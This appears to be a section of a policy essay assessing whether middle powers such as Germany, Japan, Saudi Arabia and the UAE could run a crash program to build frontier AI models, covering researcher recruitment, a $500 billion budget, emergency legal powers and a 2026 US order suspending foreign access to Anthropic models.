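| Group | People | Cost over four years | Per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 7 | $2.5 billion | $89 million |
| Senior researchers | 150 | $10 billion | $17 million |
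| Technical staff | 3,000 | $40 billion | $3.3 million |
| Compensation for shares that recruits give up | – | At least $10 billion | – |

Leicht says he is speculating about the order of magnitude, and his numbers are not quite consistent. He puts a senior researcher's pay at $5–8 million a year, which would come to $3–5 billion for 150 people, less than half of what he budgets. His budget may be closer to the market price. *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (Schneier, 2026) mentions a reported offer from Meta of $250 million over four years to a single researcher. The pay for ordinary staff is so high because a state project can't offer shares that might multiply in value.

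Developers have built strong models with far fewer than 3,000 people. The Decoder's *US think tank warns of reverse brain drain in China's AI sector* reports on a study that found 211 authors across five DeepSeek papers, including the one on R1. Of these, 31 contributed to all five. The Economist analyzed 483 contributors to GPT-5, a list that includes marketing, design and leadership staff. Contributor lists leave out many people who run data centers or build internal tools, but they suggest that Leicht's 157 founders and senior researchers are enough for the core of a frontier team.

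His 3,000 technical staff would suit a program that competes with OpenAI for years. A program meant only to reach the frontier as it stood at the start could manage with about 500, who would cost $1.7 billion a year at his rate for ordinary staff.

Leicht also wants most of the staff to be former employees of frontier developers, which he says have staffs in the mid-thousands. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's AI laboratory have 5,000 people each, hiring 1,500 of them would take a tenth of the total, and their employers and possibly the US government would resist. A 500-person program that hired 50 people from those companies looks much more feasible. Meta hired about 50 researchers from its competitors in the summer of 2025, though few governments could match its offers.

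Assembling such a core would probably take three to six months, since recruits have to negotiate, serve out notice periods and move their families. Hiring the remaining staff might take a year. Leicht would speed this up by buying about half of the AI sector in the participating countries, including teams at companies like Mistral, for $25 billion. He would break up the acquired organizations, because he thinks top researchers see them as failed players.

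### Where the researchers are

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts people who have written AI research, filed patents or released models. The Economist counted lead authors at the December 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference.

| Country | AI authors and inventors, 2025 | NeurIPS lead authors, 2025 | 3,000 staff as a share of the authors and inventors |
|---|---|---|---|
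| United States | 220,520 | 1,810 | 1% |
| Germany | 48,520 | 210 | 6% |
| Japan | 6,280 | 76 | 48% |
| Saudi Arabia | 3,430 | 10 | 87% |
| United Arab Emirates | 3,090 | 28 | 97% |

Japan's total is lower than Singapore's, which seems implausible for a country with so many large technology companies. The count may miss engineers who publish little or only in Japanese. But Japan also does poorly in research output. The Asia Business Daily's *US AI's 'Hidden Ally' China... "40% of Elite Researchers Are Zhongchuk"* cites a ranking of the leading AI research institutions that includes 15 in the United States, six in China and none in Japan.

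Germany has enough AI researchers and engineers for a program of any size discussed here. *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), by the Berlin think tank Interface, counts over 17,000 whose jobs directly involve deep learning, the technique behind modern AI models. Interface identified them by sorting profiles with a language model that was right in 80 of 100 test cases. Science|Business' *Germany, Netherlands and Italy gain AI researchers, France loses out* (2026) reports that their number grew by 65 percent in a year. Migration and new graduates can hardly explain that growth, so many of the additions were probably people already in the country who changed jobs or job titles.

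The Gulf monarchies recruit abroad. The National's *UAE is magnet for AI professionals as countries compete for skilled workers* (2026) reports that the UAE had a net inflow of 4.4 AI professionals per 10,000 LinkedIn members in 2025, compared with 1.22 in the United States. According to Interface, a third of the AI professionals in the UAE took their first degree in India, so a crash program could count on few of them to be loyal to the UAE as their home country.

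None of these sources shows how many German- or Japanese-trained researchers work for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The number could be large, since MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) found that 42 percent of the world's top AI researchers worked outside their home countries in 2022. Recent moves have made little difference. Stanford HAI puts the 12-month average net flow of authors and inventors in 2025 at −2.4 for Germany, 0 for Japan, +2.6 for the UAE and +3.1 for Saudi Arabia.

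### Whether an emergency would bring them home

The best evidence on how quickly a state could recruit researchers comes from Chinese researchers in the United States, who have faced political suspicion and visa trouble for years while Beijing has tried to win them back. One Chinese scheme offers salaries above $100,000, research grants and help with housing. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed up a sample of these researchers who had presented at NeurIPS in 2019. According to The Economist, 87 percent were still in the United States in 2025. So 13 percent left in six years, while a crash program would need its people within a year.

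Researchers are more likely to return home when there is good work for them there. Among Chinese NeurIPS researchers with foreign graduate degrees, the share who had returned rose from 12 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2025. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* names two of the returnees. Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot AI after a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI to become chief AI scientist at Tencent. Both went to companies with money and chips. A German researcher in San Francisco would probably want the same before moving to Munich, which is a reason to order chips before recruiting widely.

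The United States has also become less attractive to AI researchers. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* reports an 89 percent drop since 2017 in the number moving there. Since September 2025, employers have faced an additional $100,000 fee for a common type of work visa. Interface finds that more AI workers now move from the United States to Europe than the other way. However, AI specialists are moving between countries less in general. Their cross-border moves fell by 12 percent in 2025, according to BCG's *Global Mobility Has Slowed, but the Race for AI Talent Has Not* (2026).

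Some emergencies drive experts away. Russia's digital minister said in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists had left the country since the invasion of Ukraine. The Gulf states, whose workforce is largely foreign, would risk a similar exodus if a war caused the emergency. A trade conflict over AI would not drive experts out of Germany or Japan, and it might persuade a few dozen well-placed expatriates to return. That could make a large difference, since 31 people formed the core of DeepSeek's research.

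### AI agents as research labor

Leicht expects most workers at a frontier developer in 2027 to be AI agents, models that carry out long computer tasks on their own. He says agents already write and run much of the code, while people mainly supply ideas and attend meetings. In a podcast interview with Reed (2026), he predicted that researchers poached from America would be "a lot slower" without OpenAI's or Anthropic's coding agents. Anthropic has already limited the use of its best models for developing rival models.

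How much slower is uncertain, because most of the figures come from the companies that sell the agents. In a December 2025 survey by Anthropic, its engineers and researchers said they used its model Claude in about 60 percent of their work and were 50 percent more productive. In a randomized trial that METR ran earlier that year, 16 experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20 percent faster, but they had taken 19 percent longer. The tools have improved greatly since, so the trial is weak evidence about the speed of work in late 2026, but it shows that people can badly misjudge their own productivity.

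Agents also can't speed up the part of research that consists of waiting for chips. Suppose that staff work limits a share *q* of the schedule, and that agents make the staff *s* times as fast. Without agents, the schedule grows by the factor

(1 − q) + q · s.

If *q* is one half and *s* is 1.5, as Anthropic's staff reported, a 24-month program takes 30 months. If agents triple the staff's speed, so that *s* is 3, it takes 48 months.

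These figures assume that the program has no agents, as Leicht's argument comes close to implying. But the program could run open-weight models on its own chips from the first day. It would then lose only the difference between today's best agents and those of four to ten months ago, plus whatever advantage the leaders have from models they keep for themselves. The loss would grow if open releases stopped.

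Leicht would spend $3 billion on foreign AI agents in the first 18 months, and offer to run some of them in the program's own data centers to make the deal attractive. Meanwhile, the program would make a coding model its first product and use it to build the next one. Starting with a coding model makes sense even with full access to American agents, because that access may not last.

### The record of corporate newcomers

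Several well-funded companies have tried to reach the frontier from scratch since 2023. The table shows how long each took to get closest to it, counting from the company's founding or, for Meta, from the rebuilding of its laboratory.

| Developer | Start | Resources | Closest approach | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (France) | April 2023 | €105 million in its first funding round, €1.7 billion in a round in 2025 | 10 months (Mistral Large, February 2024) | Follower, well behind the frontier |
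| DeepSeek (China) | July 2023 | About 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips bought by its parent, a hedge fund | 18 months (R1, January 2025) | One of several Chinese followers |
| xAI (United States) | March 2023 | About $12 billion by the end of 2024, then some 200,000 chips | 28 months (Grok 4, July 2025) | Rents its Colossus cluster to Anthropic |
| Meta's rebuilt laboratory (United States) | June 2025 | Meta's data centers, $14.3 billion for a stake in the data company Scale AI | At most 16 months (Muse Spark Open, October 2026) | By its own account, has the best American open-weight model |

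Mistral's founders came from Meta and Google DeepMind and knew how to train large models. Ten months after founding the company, they ranked their new model second only to GPT-4 among commercially available models. GPT-4 was almost a year old by then, and Mistral never got closer. Leicht counts Mistral among the companies that have not come anywhere near parity.

DeepSeek contradicts his view that a program needs mostly former frontier employees. More than half of its 211 authors had never left China for study or work, and only 24 percent had any experience in the United States. But DeepSeek didn't keep the position it reached with R1. In December 2025 it scored a point below OpenAI's o3 on Epoch's index, eight months after o3 came out.

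xAI had more chips in one place than almost anyone and, with Grok 4, one of the best models in the world for a short time. It released that model ten months after Colossus came online, so even a company that hired from all the leading laboratories needed most of a year to turn new chips into a frontier model. Meta had run AI laboratories for over a decade before it started again with new leaders and enormous salaries. Leicht describes the result as "embattled by internal melodrama", and says neither company seems to see a business case for being second-best.

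Based on this record, a program with chips and some experienced people should come within a year of the frontier after one to two and a half years, but probably won't stay that close. That supports Leicht's expectation of a respectable first model within months of the first data centers opening, but gives less support to his hope of a frontier model after two years. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021, is the clearest case of a newcomer that reached the frontier and stayed there, and it took about three years to overtake GPT-4.

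The table overstates the odds of success because it leaves out companies that never came close. Inflection, an American startup, raised $1.3 billion in 2023 and lost most of its staff to Microsoft the next year. State-backed efforts such as the UAE's Falcon models have not reached the frontier either. The four developers could also buy access to the leading models, and papers disclosed more at the time. A state that starts because of a cutoff would have neither advantage.

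A state has some strengths that these companies lacked. It needs no customers in the first years, so nearly all of its staff can work on the model. It can keep funding the project after a failed training run that might have bankrupted a startup, and it can merge domestic teams that would otherwise compete for the same few experts. But it would have to pay a researcher many times the salary of a head of government and defend that in parliament. It would also be tempted to choose the project's leaders for their nationality or political connections. Leicht tries to limit interference by giving each government a senior official who handles all contact with the project and has no say in technical work, but few governments would spend tens of billions on those terms.

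Leicht puts the cost of his whole project at $500 billion, and told Reed that it rises by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. A government unsure whether it will ever need such a program can pay a few hundred people to train and adapt open models now, at a small fraction of that cost. If the crisis came, they would already have worked together for years, and the program would skip most of the three to six months of recruiting.

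## Money and emergency powers

Chips would cost a crash program far more than researchers' salaries. In Leicht's $500 billion plan for a coalition of middle powers, 13 percent of the money goes to staff and almost 60 percent to chips and data centers.

### The $500 billion budget

Leicht scatters his estimates through the essay. Collected in one place, they look like this.

| Item | Cost over four years | Share |
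|---|---|---|
| About 3 million chips and the data centers to hold them | $275–300 billion | 58% |
| Political compensation | $80 billion | 16% |
| Staff | $65 billion | 13% |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion | 5% |
| Renting chips until the first data centers open | $25 billion | 5% |
| Electricity, grid upgrades and power stations | $13 billion | 3% |
| Foreign AI agents | $3 billion | 1% |
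| Total | $486–511 billion | |

The sum is right, and the order of magnitude is plausible. In 2024, Belfield extrapolated the growth of training runs and expected the largest run possible by 2030 to require hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment.

Leicht's figure for the largest item, which works out at $92,000–100,000 per chip including the building, may be too low. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data center costs $50–60 billion. At that price, the 5–6 gigawatts Leicht assumes would cost $250–360 billion, which fits his figure. But 3 million chips would probably draw 7.4–8.7 gigawatts with cooling, which would cost $370–520 billion. Even if Huang was counting only the power for the computing hardware, the cost would be $310–370 billion. Neither of these higher ranges includes the premium Leicht expects an inexperienced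 buyer to pay, or the rise in memory prices since Huang spoke.

Leicht's electricity estimate is certainly too low, though this hardly affects the total. He allows $3 billion for running costs, but running all the chips would take eight gigawatts, or 70 terawatt-hours a year. Even at a low price of $60 per megawatt-hour, that would cost $4.2 billion a year, so the $3 billion would last less than nine months.

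The $80 billion for political compensation is the least certain item. It would pay for cheaper electricity for households and industry, money for the regions that host data centers, and cash for people who lose out from AI. Leicht calls it "effectively a package of bribes" and justifies the amount only by comparing it with the hundreds of billions that governments spent during Covid and the energy crisis. The core members of his coalition have about 520 million inhabitants, so the money comes to around $150 per person over four years, which seems too little to win over someone who has lost a job.

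Leicht budgets nothing for subsidies after the project has a frontier model, though he expects governments to provide them for the foreseeable future because the project would lack the American companies' customers. He also includes no reserve for overruns. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine 2009) gives the original estimate for the American atomic bomb as $148 million for 1942 to 1944. The project had cost $2.2 billion by 1946.

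In return, the governments would own the company. Leicht compares this to Airbus, in which European states took on the early risk and kept a stake. The governments could sell part of the company to recover some of their money if the project succeeded, but they would be left mostly with aging chips if it failed.

### Shares of GDP

Leicht's budget averages $125 billion a year. At his prices, a smaller program with 300,000 chips and 500 technical staff would cost about $40 billion over four years, or $10 billion a year, if it made no acquisitions, rented no chips and paid no political compensation. The table shows both as shares of GDP in 2026.

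| Payer | GDP | $125 billion a year | $10 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | $5.5 trillion | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Japan | $4.3 trillion | 2.9% | 0.2% |
| Saudi Arabia | $1.3 trillion | 9.3% | 0.7% |
| United Arab Emirates | $0.7 trillion | 19% | 1.5% |
| EU, Canada and Australia together | $27.4 trillion | 0.5% | 0.04% |
| United States, for comparison | $32.6 trillion | 0.4% | 0.03% |

The usual comparisons for a national effort of this kind are the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program. According to Stine, each took 0.4 percent of American GDP in its most expensive year. In 2008 dollars, the Manhattan Project cost $22 billion over five fiscal years and Apollo cost $98 billion over 14.

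Leicht's project would be about as heavy a burden for the United States as Apollo was. For Germany alone it would be almost six times as heavy as Apollo, and for Japan seven times. The real gap is wider, because the table shows four-year averages for Leicht's project, while Apollo's 0.4 percent is a peak. Spending on Apollo in 1966 was more than twice its annual average. If spending on a German program peaked at only one and a half times its average, it would take 3.4 percent of GDP in the peak year.

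Spending 2 or 3 percent of GDP on one technology project would be a lot, roughly what European countries spend on their armed forces, but governments have spent far more when they felt threatened. The United States spent over 40 percent of GDP on defense in 1943 and 1944, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which War Saw the Highest Defense Spending?* (2020).

### Gulf wealth

The Gulf monarchies can draw on savings as well as income. The three largest UAE sovereign wealth funds held $1.974 trillion in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's top 3 sovereign wealth fund assets set to jump* (2026), and Leicht's whole budget would take a quarter of that. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) had an estimated $1.15 trillion in mid-2025, according to Zawya, and the same budget would take over 40 percent of it.

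Much of this wealth is hard to turn into cash quickly. PIF holds a large share of its assets in property, private companies and half-built megaprojects, several of which it has delayed or scaled down. The CFA Institute reports that PIF put about $199 billion into domestic projects in the four years to 2025, about 70 percent of its total investment. A $500 billion program over four years would therefore need about 1.8 times as much as PIF invested in total during that period. All the region's funds together are on course to invest only $136 billion in 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's Mubadala leads as Mena SWFs spend Dh374 billion despite US-Iran war* (2026).

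The war with Iran has also made such a plan harder to fund. *The IMF cuts its 2026 growth forecasts across the Gulf* (Clowes, 2026) notes that in April the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected the Saudi and Emirati economies to grow in 2026. By October it expected the Saudi economy to shrink by 3.3 percent and the Emirati economy by 3.9 percent. *IMF sees GCC's non-oil economy shrinking 0.8% this year as war spreads* (EnterpriseAM, 2026) reports that the UAE's current account surplus, its foreign earnings minus its foreign spending, will fall from 13.3 to 4.8 percent of GDP. That leaves about $32 billion a year, a quarter of what the full program would cost. Since most of the cost would be imported chips, the UAE would have to sell foreign assets to cover the rest.

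The IMF's forecast also assumed that the Strait of Hormuz would begin to reopen in March 2027. In December, Chatham House's *The Iran war is squeezing the Gulf's plans for life after oil* (2026) reported that there was still no agreement to reopen it and that the war was eroding financial reserves.

The smaller program is still easy to afford. Mubadala, a single Abu Dhabi fund, invested $26.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, enough to pay for the program for more than two and a half years.

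### Whether one state could pay

Leicht thinks no single country could carry out the project, because private investors in middle powers have too little capital and no government could pay for it alone. *Capability club*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), also calls the cost of catching up "likely prohibitive" for individual national budgets, but gives no figure.

For Germany, the claim looks wrong on the numbers. Leicht himself compares the sum to Germany's special debt packages. In March 2025, the German parliament created a €500 billion fund for infrastructure, though the government can spread that over twelve years. Borrowing the money legally would be harder. The constitution limits new federal debt, and parliament can suspend the limit only in an emergency beyond the government's control. In 2023 the Constitutional Court struck down the transfer of €60 billion in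 unused pandemic credit to climate projects, partly because the government hadn't shown a sufficient link to the emergency. Since 2025, however, the limit has exempted spending on defense, intelligence and IT security above 1 percent of GDP, and a government could probably book part of an AI program under that exemption.

Japan's public debt is already more than twice its GDP, and adding another 2.9 percent of GDP a year would worry lenders. But Japan holds over $1 trillion in foreign reserves, and Nvidia wants to be paid in dollars. Japan could pay for the chips if it accepted higher interest rates and a political fight over the budget. Saudi Arabia and the UAE could pay for the full program only by drawing down savings meant for when their oil income declines.

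So each of the four could finance the smaller program alone, and Germany and Japan could finance even the large one in an emergency. Leicht also argues for a coalition on the grounds that only a bloc could withstand American pressure. That argument is more convincing, and it doesn't depend on money.

### The coalition he proposes instead

Leicht would start with the EU, Canada and Australia, and keep an invitation open to Britain, Japan and South Korea, which he thinks are too dependent on American protection to join reliably. If the first three paid in proportion to GDP, Germany would pay $100 billion over four years. If Britain, Japan and South Korea also joined, the total would fall to a third of a percent of the members' combined GDP.

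Each member would contribute something besides money. Canada and Britain have researchers, Australia and Norway have room and energy for data centers, and Japan and South Korea make parts of the chip supply chain. Countries outside the core could buy guaranteed access at one level below members, without full voting rights. This is the most likely role for the Gulf states, because Leicht wants liberal democracies at the center.

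A coalition, unlike a single state, also risks losing members. Leicht would have members hand over most of their money, people and infrastructure in advance, in a form they couldn't reclaim. A member that withdrew early would lose its shares. This would discourage members from leaving, but it would also make governments think longer before joining, and six months of treaty negotiations would delay a crash program as much as transformers arriving six months late.

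Other proposals for pooling resources would require less of their members. ECFR wants the EU to lead a club that includes India and to share its planned "gigafactories", a €20 billion program for supercomputers with up to 100,000 AI chips. Leicht considers such half measures useless against the frontier, but this one would cover much of a smaller program. Belfield suggests that the United States and its allies form a public-private partnership to train frontier models at secure sites. Allies would get access and a say, and chips wouldn't be a problem. But a U.S.-led project would be of little use to a state that wants its own model because the United States has cut it off.

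### What emergency powers add

The Manhattan Project took only 1 percent of federal spending in its peak year, but budget figures don't include the help it got from a government that already controlled the economy. It had top priority for scarce materials, and when copper for its magnets ran short, the Treasury lent it about 13,000 tons of silver.

An AI program could use four powers of this sort.

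**Requisition** and **suspended permitting** would shorten the wait for equipment, buildings and sites, but only inside the country.

**Directed labor** means ordering people into jobs or forbidding them to quit. It could keep electricians and network technicians on a site. It is nearly useless for researchers, because a government can't order people to have good ideas, and the best candidates live in California, outside its jurisdiction.

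A guaranteed purchase removes a supplier's risk. In 2020 the US government ordered hundreds of millions of doses of Covid vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked, so manufacturers could build production lines during the trials. A state could do the same for cooling equipment or fuel cells. It would need money and a procurement office willing to accept waste, but no emergency law.

### The law in Germany and Japan

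German law reserves the strongest of these powers for war. The constitution allows parliament, by a two-thirds majority, to declare a state of defense if an armed attack has begun or is imminent, or a "state of tension" as a preliminary stage. Statutes from the 1950s and 1960s then let the government direct production, requisition goods and keep workers in essential jobs. The constitution doesn't define a state of tension, so parliament could in theory declare one over an AI cutoff, but the declaration would be directed at an ally.

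In peacetime, the German state can expropriate property only for the public good, under a law, and with compensation. In September 2022 the government used its Energy Security Act to take control of the German refineries of the Russian oil company Rosneft, without formally taking ownership, but it has no comparable law for data centers. The EU's Chips Act of 2023 lets the European Commission impose priority orders on certain chip factories in a crisis, but those factories don't make chips like Blackwell. A German program would therefore have to begin with a new law.

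Japan's constitution has no general emergency clause, a reaction to the government's almost unlimited wartime powers under the mobilization law of 1938. If Japan came under attack, the authorities could requisition supplies and order workers in construction and transport to help, though those who refused would face no penalty. The Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 covers chips and cloud software but works mainly through subsidies and stockpiles.

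An older law, passed during the 1973 oil crisis, may be more useful to a Japanese program. It lets the government tell companies to produce or sell goods vital to daily life or the economy. In March 2020 the government used it to buy masks directly from manufacturers and send them to Hokkaido. Officials could try to extend it to servers.

Japanese ministries often get their way through informal requests, which domestic companies seldom refuse but an American cloud company might. Acquiring land is also difficult. Resistance by farmers and their supporters delayed the opening of Tokyo's Narita airport from 1971 to 1978, and governments have been wary of forced land purchases since. This is another reason to use industrial sites whose owners are willing to sell.

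### How Gulf rulers differ

In the Gulf, the people who would decide on a crash program already control most of what it would need. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman is Saudi Arabia's prime minister and chairs the Public Investment Fund, which owns the national AI company, Humain. In Abu Dhabi, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother, is national security adviser and chairs both the AI company G42 and the emirate's largest wealth fund. Neither Saudi Arabia nor the UAE has a parliament that could refuse the money. *Sovereign Wealth Funds and Foreign Policy* (Roll 2026) describes the large Gulf funds as a way for their governments to invest in their own power, so using them for a strategic project would not be new.

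A ruler can therefore start in days what would take a German chancellor months. The same lack of restraint makes foreign companies hesitate to put chips worth billions within the ruler's reach. In 2017, for example, the Saudi government held hundreds of princes and businessmen in a Riyadh hotel and said it had recovered more than $100 billion in settlements. The power to direct labor is also weakest there, because most workers are foreign.

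### Germany's gas terminals of 2022

The best recent example of Germany building quickly in an emergency is the import terminal for liquefied natural gas (LNG) at Wilhelmshaven, on the North Sea. Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced on February 27, 2022, three days after Russia invaded Ukraine, that Germany would build LNG terminals. Work on the pier began on May 5 and took 194 days. The terminal opened on December 17, less than ten months after the announcement. Leicht cites the episode as evidence that Germany can build large projects quickly in a crisis.

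Several of the emergency tools helped. A special law that took effect on June 1 let authorities skip the environmental impact assessment for urgently needed floating terminals, shortened the time for objections and sent lawsuits directly to the highest administrative court. The government chartered the ships that turn the liquid back into gas, so no company had to take the risk that demand would fall. It also accepted high costs, and by November 2022 it expected its floating terminals to cost over €6 billion, more than twice the original budget.

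Much of this would work for data centers. A data center law could copy the gas law almost paragraph by paragraph, and rented generators could serve a similar purpose to the chartered gas ships.

But the complicated part of the terminal at Wilhelmshaven, the ship, had been in service since 2018, and Germany had only to build a pier and about 26 kilometers of pipeline. An AI program can't charter 240,000 Blackwell chips the way Germany chartered the ship. Foreign suppliers, above all American gas exporters, were also eager to help in 2022, whereas the US government might want an AI program to fail.

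Public consent would be harder to get too. Voters understood what a winter without gas would mean and could tell whether the terminal worked, but they can't easily judge whether the country needs a model that is 8 points better on an index. Even for gas, the urgency faded quickly. Residents of Rügen island fought a later terminal for months, and one at Stade, near Hamburg, missed its planned start in the winter of 2023–24 by more than a year. A crash program for AI would have to keep its emergency status for at least two years, much longer than the gas terminals needed it.

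### Why well-funded programs fail

Nuclear history suggests that a program can fail despite having money, legal powers and equipment. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans asked why so many states took so long to build a bomb or never managed it. In *Botching the Bomb*, an article published that year, he counted seven countries that launched dedicated weapons programs before 1970, all of which succeeded, after about seven years on average. Of ten that started later, only three had succeeded, after about 17 years.

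Technology had spread in the meantime, so Hymans looked for the cause in management. He argues that scientists do good work when they can follow professional standards, report bad news and settle technical disputes themselves. Rulers who govern through personal loyalty tend to interfere. They set impossible deadlines, play rival teams against each other and punish failure, so the scientists learn to hide problems. Hymans's main example is Iraq under Saddam Hussein. China succeeded in 1964 because senior officials shielded the weapons scientists from Mao's upheavals.

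Iraq also tried a crash program in the strict sense. After it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, its leaders ordered a bomb within months, using uranium from reactor fuel. The scientists hadn't finished when the war began in January.

The slowdown after 1970 has other possible explanations. Suppliers tightened export controls in those years, and the states that started late were mostly poorer and had fewer engineers. Hymans's theory probably accounts for part of the difference, but it is hard to say how much. Still, AI research looks vulnerable to the failure he describes, because a team has to choose experiments based on thin evidence and abandon expensive runs that go wrong. If nobody dares to tell the minister that a run has failed, the program may lose months of computing time.

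On this theory, Germany and Japan have an advantage over the Gulf states because their civil servants and scientists are better protected from political leaders. But Hymans also argued in 2011 that Japan would struggle to build a bomb because too many ministries, companies and local governments can block a change in nuclear policy. An AI program would face some of the same obstacles. Gulf rulers also don't always interfere. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, has long been professionally managed because the royal family has largely left its engineers alone.

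South Korea's steel industry is an example of a state getting this right. In 1969 the World Bank concluded that the country had no comparative advantage in steel, according to *Against Comparative Advantage*. South Korea had almost no iron ore and little capital, and the world's most efficient producer, Nippon Steel, was in neighboring Japan. The US Export-Import Bank then refused a loan for POSCO, a new state-backed steel company. The government went ahead anyway. In 1981 the World Bank called POSCO the world's most efficient steel producer, and by 1985 its costs were below Nippon Steel's.

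POSCO fits Hymans's argument well. President Park Chung-hee was eager for the steelworks, but he gave its head, Park Tae-joon, written authority to choose suppliers without interference from politicians. State-led steel projects without such protection have often gone badly. Nigeria began building a huge steelworks at Ajaokuta around 1980, and decades later the plant had still not produced steel from ore.

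POSCO's case is less encouraging about speed, because the company needed twelve years to earn the World Bank's praise in an industry whose best methods changed slowly. It also learned those methods from the industry's leaders, the Japanese steelmakers, who supplied the designs and trained its engineers. Japan paid for part of the first plant under a treaty that settled colonial claims. *Against Comparative Advantage*, whose author worked on the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce when it decided against a "BritGPT", draws a modest lesson from the case. It recommends national laboratories that extend the best open models and provide a fallback, while access to American models stays the priority. A state that wanted parity in AI would need the kind of help POSCO got from Japan, and the companies that could provide it are mostly American.

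## How other states could block a program

The US government can restrict access to most frontier models and to nearly all the chips a crash program would need. Until June 2026, it had applied export controls only to the chips.

### The June 2026 cutoff

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic let only a small group of partners use it for defensive work on software and networks.

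On the evening of June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals, it switched both models off worldwide within hours but kept its older models available.

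Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and the US government had learned of their report. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that Anthropic had refused either to fix the flaw or to withdraw the model. Anthropic considered the flaw minor. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that weaker models found the same software vulnerabilities in the company's own tests. One of these models was Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the order didn't cover.

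Access returned in stages. On June 26, a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the partners as American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. In the same week, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a few approved customers at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its foreign partners' access to Mythos 5.

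### What the cutoff proved

The direct damage was limited because Fable 5 had been on sale for three days and customers could switch to an older Anthropic model or to a competitor's. Woodward and Rogoyski think the episode matters because the US government withdrew a commercial model by letter, without notice or published criteria, and at first without exceptions for allies. Customers usually had no claim against Anthropic, which was obeying the law.

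The order's legal basis was also disputed. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately and without public consultation. But the department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely didn't count as an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought the law didn't yet cover it. A customer with employees in Canada sued over the order. A court might eventually limit such letters, but a government that loses access would have to act before the ruling.

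Allied governments drew different conclusions. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that Europe's governments couldn't build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Leicht was struck that the US government hadn't seriously considered the effect on allies, who lost access as a by-product of domestic policy. In *Emergency Pod* (Schneider 2026), the policy analyst Chris McGuire complained that Canadians had lost access to American models while chips could still go to China. The best argument for a domestic fallback is that better diplomacy might prevent a deliberate cutoff but offers less protection against an accidental one.

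CEPA argues that the ban pushed European and Asian buyers toward other suppliers, including Chinese developers of open-weight models. But China could also restrict its companies' future releases, and Woodward and Rogoyski think it might if someone used Chinese models against Chinese interests.

They compare the cutoff with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis afterwards. That possibility was enough to make Europe fund its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou, and the three systems together cost tens of billions of dollars.

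The comparison explains why allies might want their own frontier models, but it is of little use in judging whether they could get them. European governments approved Galileo's development in 2002, and its first services began in December 2016. They could take 14 years because GPS kept working in the meantime and a satellite signal doesn't become obsolete when a competitor improves. Europe could also build the satellites and atomic clocks itself, whereas an AI program would have to buy its chips from American companies.

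### How the US government could deny chips

US law gives the government much clearer authority over chips than over access to a running model. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license for sensitive goods. The department's foreign direct product rule extends this authority to goods made abroad with American technology. TSMC uses American equipment, so the rule covers an Nvidia chip that goes straight from Taiwan to Germany. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, kept this worldwide reach, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

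In January 2025, the Biden administration proposed sorting countries into three tiers for access to advanced AI chips. Eighteen close allies, including Germany and Japan, would have had preferential access, and most other countries would have faced caps. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the plan, and the November rule formally repealed it.

As of December 2026, buyers in Germany and Japan normally need no license for American AI chips. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) confirms that the November rule doesn't ban these chips in allied countries' data centers. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains that about 40 other countries already needed licenses and that the rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*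 (2026) notes that the U.S. government can designate more destinations. The government published the rule only three days before it took effect, and an "is informed" letter to Nvidia would take effect the day it was sent.

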